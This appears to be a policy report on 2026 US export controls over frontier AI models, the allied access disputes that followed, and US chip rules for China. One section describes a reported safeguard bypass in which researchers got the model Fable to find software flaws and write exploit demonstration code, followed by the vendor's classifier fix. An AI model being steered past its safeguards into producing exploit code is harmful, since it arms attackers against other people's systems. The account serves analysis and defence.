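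Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo about a tighter arrangement, in which the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes the memo from a report by The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives the strongest account, citing a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

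These accounts are mostly consistent. Nobody has reported a letter, a licence requirement or a threatened penalty for GPT-5.6, but it is still unclear whether the caution was advice or a threat.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-week delay removed a danger.

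| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved US institutions, with more under discussion | About 20 approved partners |
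| 9 July | Public, worldwide | Approved US institutions, with more under discussion | Public |

### The reported bypass and Anthropic's reply

The government has not published its evidence. The fullest version of its case comes from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides showed that users could get round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

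The trusted company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to the government himself. Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, so it is unlikely to have reported the finding without reason.

Semafor reported a separate worry, that Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry has little to do with Fable's safeguards, but it is a much better fit for the law Lutnick cited, which concerns technology reaching an adversary's military intelligence services.

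On the night of the order, Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. By 30 June, Anthropic had tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Before release, testers including the American government and Britain's AISI had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

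Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, weeks after filing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic has some outside support. A security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, considered them ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they can't show how much further a skilled attacker might have taken the same bypass. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on severity, but officials may have seen something they have not released.

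It is harder to judge who behaved badly. The administration told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warning. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick when his department first raised its concern and whether it had requested a voluntary pause, and the answers would settle much of the question.

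Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Anthropic's own publicity also helped the government's case. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that some government will eventually believe a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release".

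### Whether nationality tracks risk

The order was aimed at foreign users, although criminals in the United States could have used the reported bypass just as easily. It also cut off Britain's AISI, which was evaluating both models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Hostile intelligence services are a real danger, but banning all foreigners is a very inefficient way to exclude them. Most of their officers are foreign nationals, so the ban formally covers them. But if an AI service has 10 million foreign users and 500 of them work for hostile governments, the ban cuts off about 20,000 people for every spy it stops. Spies are also the users most able to borrow an American's account. The rule Lutnick cited applies to a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, and a ban limited to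 nationals of the listed countries would have matched the stated danger more closely.

The order makes more sense if officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone until Anthropic had fixed it. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what foreigners receive, but gives it no general power to recall a product from Americans. A ban on foreigners had the effect of a recall because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. Whether officials planned this is unknown. If they did, the ban's breadth was reasonable as a security measure but much harder to defend as a use of export law.

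The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter corrected this by largely replacing nationality with employment as the test. Employment is a better guide to risk than a passport, because an employer can vet its staff and monitor what they do. But the list of approved institutions was entirely American, so access still depended on the employer's nationality. A British engineer could use Mythos 5 from 26 June at an approved American bank, but not at a British bank.

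### Whether the withdrawal reduced harm

Withdrawing a model reduces harm only to the extent that attackers could do more with it than with the next best model they can get. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, that difference was close to zero for the flaws described in Amazon's report. An attacker who lost Fable could have switched immediately to GPT-5.5 or Kimi, and the US government has no power to recall Kimi, which is a Chinese model.

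Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so withdrawing it did remove a special ability, but the people who lost it were vetted defenders. More than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). Withdrawing Mythos could have reduced harm if one partner really was passing access to China, although removing only that partner would have done the same without cutting off the others.

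There is a reasonable argument for the shutdown as a precaution. An official who receives a serious warning on a Friday cannot know by that evening how far a bypass goes. If there is even a small chance that it gives anyone on the internet access to everything Mythos can do, a short halt does little harm and gives officials time to find out. That argument supports a halt of days rather than weeks. It also applies to other models with the same weakness, but the government took no action against them.

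Anthropic's fix raises further doubts about what the order achieved. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. Requests that Fable refuses go to Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic could identify the same flaws, so the new classifier may have reassured officials more than it kept information from attackers.

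The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, at least on Anthropic's evidence. A developer that scores its own products has a conflict of interest, so CAISI or another outside tester would have to check the result. The scale could still help officials match the remedy to the problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) identifies the lack of proportionate remedies as the main weakness of the American system.

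The shutdown also had commercial costs that outlasted it. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that overly strict controls encourage customers to switch to foreign alternatives even when these are worse. A company that builds its product on an American model now has to plan for losing access to it without notice.

### How export controls reach software

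The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover software and technical information as well as goods. BIS can require a licence from a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the use of a letter was not new, but calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented.

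If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if an American firm shows a controlled engine design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats the design as exported to India. This rule is why the order could apply to Anthropic's own employees.

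*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person in the world. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies.

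### Weights, answers and access

Even if the government can control a frontier model, it still has to show that a foreigner who uses the model receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between control of the weights, of the model's answers and of any access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because whoever has them can run the model. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. Mayer Brown notes that the rule controlled weights, not models, and did not address whether a model counts as technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation, and stopped enforcing it. Lutnick therefore had no listed category for weights to rely on in June 2026.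 The rule would not have helped him much with Fable's users anyway, because they never receive the weights.

A model's answers might count as controlled technology, which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer containing a working cyberweapon could plausibly qualify, unlike a holiday itinerary. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and did not identify any category of dangerous answers.

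The order therefore depends on treating access as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's position. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

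The government could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable should not count as a release of technology just because it could be used for distillation. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who ask a few questions a day, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of requests to copy the model.

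The same essay suggests that Anthropic might not have been subject to control at all, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger argument about access, because if users never receive the software, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

The government could restrict access on a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary control for any model above stated technical limits, so that every developer would know whether it was covered. Sanctions law is another possibility, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but its exception for "informational materials" might cover a model's answers. A new statute would be the most secure basis. Rozenshtein thinks the existing authority is plausible enough to take seriously, but still wants Congress to set standards and a process. Days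 before the letter arrived, Amodei had made a similar proposal that the government be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

### The lawsuits

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in the federal court in Washington to have the export order set aside. Anthropic itself did not challenge the order in court. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

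Legion was well placed to sue. Courts often defer to the government on national security, but Legion was an American company losing business because its Canadian programmers could not use a product that had been on public sale the week before. The court never ruled on the merits because Legion dropped the suit in July, after access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

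The government's reading of export law therefore remains untested in court, and Lutnick's last letter leaves him free to use it again. A future challenger would face the same risk that the controls end before a court rules. Legion took 11 days to file, and the controls ended a week later.

Anthropic's own lawsuits concern the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. They are relevant to whether the administration was retaliating, though they do not depend on export law. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August. In the Washington case, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain under a different law. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit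 Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

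## How allied governments negotiate for access to American models

When the export order of June 2026 ended, allied governments still had no right to use the American models they most wanted. They asked for access before and after the order, at summits, through their cyber agencies and in talks with the companies. They have since signed declarations about supply chains, but their access to the models still depends on informal permission.

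### What each side wants

Allied governments mainly want to use the strongest models for defence. A national cyber agency with Mythos could search the country's tax and hospital systems for flaws before criminals find them. Governments also want early warning of what a new model can do, so their evaluators need to test it before release. And they want some assurance that nobody will withdraw a model once their banks and hospitals rely on it.

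Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued publicly at the G7 summit in June that safe European use of the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States, because their financial systems are interconnected (The National, 2026). This is a good argument for giving banks access, since an attack that stops payments in Frankfurt also leaves banks in New York short of money. It is weaker for something like a national land registry, whose failure would hardly affect Americans.

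American officials want to secure American systems first and keep the models away from rivals. They also want to sell American technology abroad and influence how other countries regulate AI. These aims conflict because every restriction gives foreign buyers a reason to doubt the supplier. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

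| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis | What allies got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Mythos to about 150 more organisations | Company announcement | Use of the model, for as long as Anthropic and Washington allow it |
| 15–17 June | G7 talks at Evian on "trusted partners" | Unnamed diplomats | Nothing definite |
| 17 June | G7 statement on frontier AI | Public joint statement | A promise to study the risks |
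| 25 June | The EU signs the Pax Silica Declaration | Signed, non-binding text | Cooperation on supply chains |
| 7–8 July | NATO summit in Ankara | Press reports of allies' demands | No public agreement on access |
| 24 September | Report that the White House wants new models tested at home before Britain gets them | Unnamed American official, confirmed by a British one | Later access for Britain |
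| 11 October | Report that the White House has changed its mind | One newspaper | Permission for companies to share |
| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Signed text | Cooperation on protecting technology |

### Mythos in more than fifteen countries

Allies' largest gain in access came from a company's decision, Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June. The expansion brought the total to about 200 participating organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic had worked with the US government and others in the weeks before. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company declined to name them.

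Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries that a person familiar with the matter gave the *Financial Times*. Only eight of NATO's 32 members are on it (Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and none of the eight borders Russia. The other six are Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026), a one-line summary of a report based on unnamed sources, adds NATO itself and the Five Eyes.

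Anthropic gave access to organisations, so a country could be on the list without its government having access. A German power company could search its own software, for example, while the German cyber agency might have no account.

The European Union wanted access for its own institutions. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. Its unnamed sources said Anthropic had told the European Commission of this over the weekend. Two weeks later, Reuters still described the EU as seeking access to study the model. Either ENISA had not yet started or the EU wanted access beyond one agency.

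There is less evidence about Japan and India. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, attributes India's inclusion in Glasswing to Anthropic itself, and Japan is on both lists of countries. But these reports describe invitations from a company and mention no request by either government, so it is unclear how hard either one pushed for access.

The June export order then barred every foreign partner from the newest version, Mythos 5, and they were still waiting for it when the order ended.

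### The talks at Evian and Ankara

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One of the diplomats said that several countries' representatives raised the idea around the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post's reprint of the story. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

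A second diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, French officials could decide which hospitals and power stations got the model, whereas if the partners were companies, Washington could still decide on each one. Executive Order 14409 uses the same term without specifying which it means.

On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session that covered access to frontier models. The G7 Research Group (2026) notes that AI company founders and chief executives had never attended such a session before. The leaders' joint statement was more modest than the talks. In it, they told finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

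Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the trusted-partner idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. But the American government did not act as if it had accepted a compromise. The institutions that Lutnick allowed to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June were all American. The diplomats may have been describing a proposal that their side liked more than Lutnick did.

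NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Two days earlier, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Politico report that European allies were demanding access to American models while AI hardly appeared on the official agenda. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that NATO had to adapt and that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. American agencies were already testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, which gave allies another reason to want it.

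Popp's argument has some basis in Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty, which commits members to help one another build up their capacity to resist attack. But the article doesn't oblige any member to share a particular technology, and an American company owns Mythos. The summit produced no public agreement on access.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain had better access than any other ally because companies usually let AISI test leading models voluntarily before release. The British and American governments signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024, and their two institutes examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI together that year. These arrangements gave Britain no legal right to access a model.

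The arrangement broke down in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and did not give it to AISI. It said it was working with the American government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

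Politico reported on 24 September that the reason was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, "because they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

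That last claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, along with American testers. The Americans may have gone first that time too, but AISI still did substantial work before the release. The September request either changed the policy or enforced it much more strictly.

President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Trump said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. This suggests a political motive in addition to the security reason the official gave.

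The companies could legally have refused a request, but refusing would have been risky for Anthropic because Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the export controls.

An evaluator that gets a model second can lose most of its testing time. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 November and gives it to American testers on 1 October. AISI has a month to test the model if it gets access the same day, but if it has to wait while the Americans use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, it gets the model on 31 October and has one day. Two weeks of testing would then delay the release to 14 November, and a company in a close race would probably release without waiting.

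AISI could still have tested Opus 5.5 after its release, but only with the safeguards on, like any customer. It could not have tested Mythos 5.1 at all, because no foreign organisation had access to it.

### What Britain gained and gave

British officials learned from early testing what attackers might soon be able to do. AISI's measurements help the National Cyber Security Centre decide when to warn hospitals and companies, and a warning is more useful before a model's release than afterwards. AISI also influenced the models, because developers could repair the weaknesses it found in their safeguards. But testing met only one of an ally's needs, since it did not let Britain use a restricted model to repair its own software.

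In return, Britain mainly offered skilled work. AISI has more money than any other government-backed AI body, according to Bloomberg. Its experts test developers' models by attacking them, free of charge. Washington also benefits, for example from the joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Britain has also offered itself as a customer. A memorandum it signed with OpenAI in July 2025 covered the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with AISI. No published agreement makes testing a condition of such business.

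On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give AISI their models before release. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had answered its questions. The Reuters article mentions no British concession. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been growing more supportive of safety work in general.

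Later events are consistent with the report. On 1 December, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. OpenAI was evidently cooperating again, although the results don't show whether AISI had the model before its release. The reversal allows companies to share but does not require it, so Britain is in the same position as in August. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was nevertheless preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

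The EU has a stronger legal position on testing, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a company supplies only to American organisations, and it cannot force a company to sell a model in the EU.

### The American AI Exports Program

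While one part of the government was restricting models, another was trying to sell them. President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department runs it. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries or regions. Each package includes chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care. The government can provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects.

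A Kenyan ministry, for instance, could buy a data centre and a medical assistant from one group of suppliers instead of negotiating with five. If it owned the machines, it could run an open-weight model on them after losing access to the American one. If it only rented computing from an American cloud company, it could lose the model and the computing at once. The program still requires sellers to comply with American export controls, so a purchase does not protect the buyer from an order like the one in June.

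### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries joined at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, 2026). The founding text, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Pax Silica Declaration*, 2025), calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to mutual economic security. It is a declaration of intent and introduces no new chip policies (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*).

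Some Indian commentators saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied that the State Department had always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors. Even so, joining brings only a small advantage in buying AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says signatories will get a "concierge" service, but argues that the initiative could do much more to complement the exports program.

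Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Reports often confuse this group with the 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity in June. That statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington therefore gained some influence over how its customers regulate American companies, though only through a political promise.

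It has also tried to use these signatures against China. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning the 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. A draft is weak evidence of policy, but this one suggests that some officials see signing as choosing a side.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica's early members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. The State Department's release lists nine partners alongside the United States: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same countries. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), relaying the *Financial Times* that day, incorrectly counted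 eight.

The declaration covers two kinds of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which quotes the State Department at length. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile state a military advantage or undue economic power. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both, and propose five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and security.

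The release does not name frontier model weights, but they would plausibly count as sensitive technology. The signatories have therefore accepted a shared responsibility for guarding American models. They address sharing those models only by acknowledging the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which would not entitle a Japanese bank, for example, to demand Mythos.

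The money behind Pax Silica is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply. In August it invited bids for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Neither project would give anyone access to a model. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent, and noted that the public listing for the cargo project showed total funding of $0 (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

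*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The group is certainly exclusive, but "blockading" is a strong word for a declaration that leaves open how it will be implemented. Washington evidently has no single list of countries it trusts with AI. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and had organisations in Glasswing, but Bean notes that critics fault Pax Silica for leaving it out. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco but do not appear on the published list of Glasswing countries.

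### The case for tiers of trusted countries

A tiered system would create such a list. Governments in the top tier might get restricted models at the same time as American agencies or soon after. Those in the next tier might get them later and for fewer uses, and the rest would get only the public versions. The trusted-partner idea at Evian was a rough version of this system.

Tiers would be fairer and more precise than the June order, which treated a British cyber agency like a Russian one. They would also save work, because American officials could agree on security rules once with each government, which would then vet its own users. The British government knows far better than the US Commerce Department which British water companies can protect their passwords. A country that wanted to move up would have a reason to improve its security, provided Washington published the requirements.

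One objection to wider access is that more users make leaks more likely. If each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. This is a reason to limit numbers and monitor use, but it is little reason to exclude foreign organisations, since a careless American bank is as risky as a careless Dutch one. A stolen account is also less serious than stolen weights, because the company can close the account.

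Tiers also cause resentment among the countries lower down. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 18 allies in a top tier for buying advanced chips and limited purchases by most other countries. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule also divided the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were in the top tier, but Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, was not.

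The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, and its own choice of partners looks quite different. Five of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco had been in Biden's second tier: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Because a country's standing can change with each American election, it is a poor basis for planning a hospital system meant to last 15 years.

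Dependence on American goodwill is therefore the most serious objection. Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, yet a request from one White House office was enough to put its testers at the back of the queue. Supporters can answer that allies already depend on American goodwill, and that a published tier would at least let them know their level of access. That is true, but the tier would help much more if it also bound Washington. For example, a health ministry that needs four months to move its systems to another model needs at least four months' notice before it loses access to the current one, but no public agreement between the United States and an ally promises any notice.

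## Access between the United States and China

Chinese developers can benefit from American technology by using American chips, training their models on the outputs of American models, and reading American research. Of these, the US government has the most control over chips, because they are physical goods that only a few companies can make.

| Route | What Chinese developers gain | Who can restrict it | Usual way round |
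|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power to train and run models | The US government, through export licences | Smuggling, or renting chips in a third country |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Mainly the American companies, by screening customers and closing accounts | Disguised requests and resold accounts |
| Published research | Methods for building and training models | Mainly the researchers and their employers, by not publishing | None needed |

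### The rules on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials loosened the rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November.

The January change covered Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that is a generation or more behind the company's best, and anything weaker. The default at the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, had been to refuse licences for such chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began to consider each application individually. The seller had to certify that the sale would not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped for use in the United States. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China,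 which let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

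The November rule deals with rented chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet, for example from a Malaysian data centre, because BIS had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this "a path of least resistance" for companies under restrictions. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

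The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except to qualifying American companies there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being sent elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

A large amount of computing means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H200s would take nearly nine months to repeat the pre-training of GLM-5, the Chinese open-weight model of February 2026, and more than a year to reach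 the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier. But the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. It would have trouble training one large model across them, but could use them to serve customers or generate training data.

BIS's November rule has a firmer legal basis than its June order against Anthropic's models. The rule controls chips, which physically cross a border, so BIS does not have to argue that access is itself an export. However, the rule does not seem to cover a Chinese company renting chips that remain in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over such rentals if it became law, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

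The November rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's export category for model weights, which officials had already stopped enforcing.

### What is known about smuggling

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

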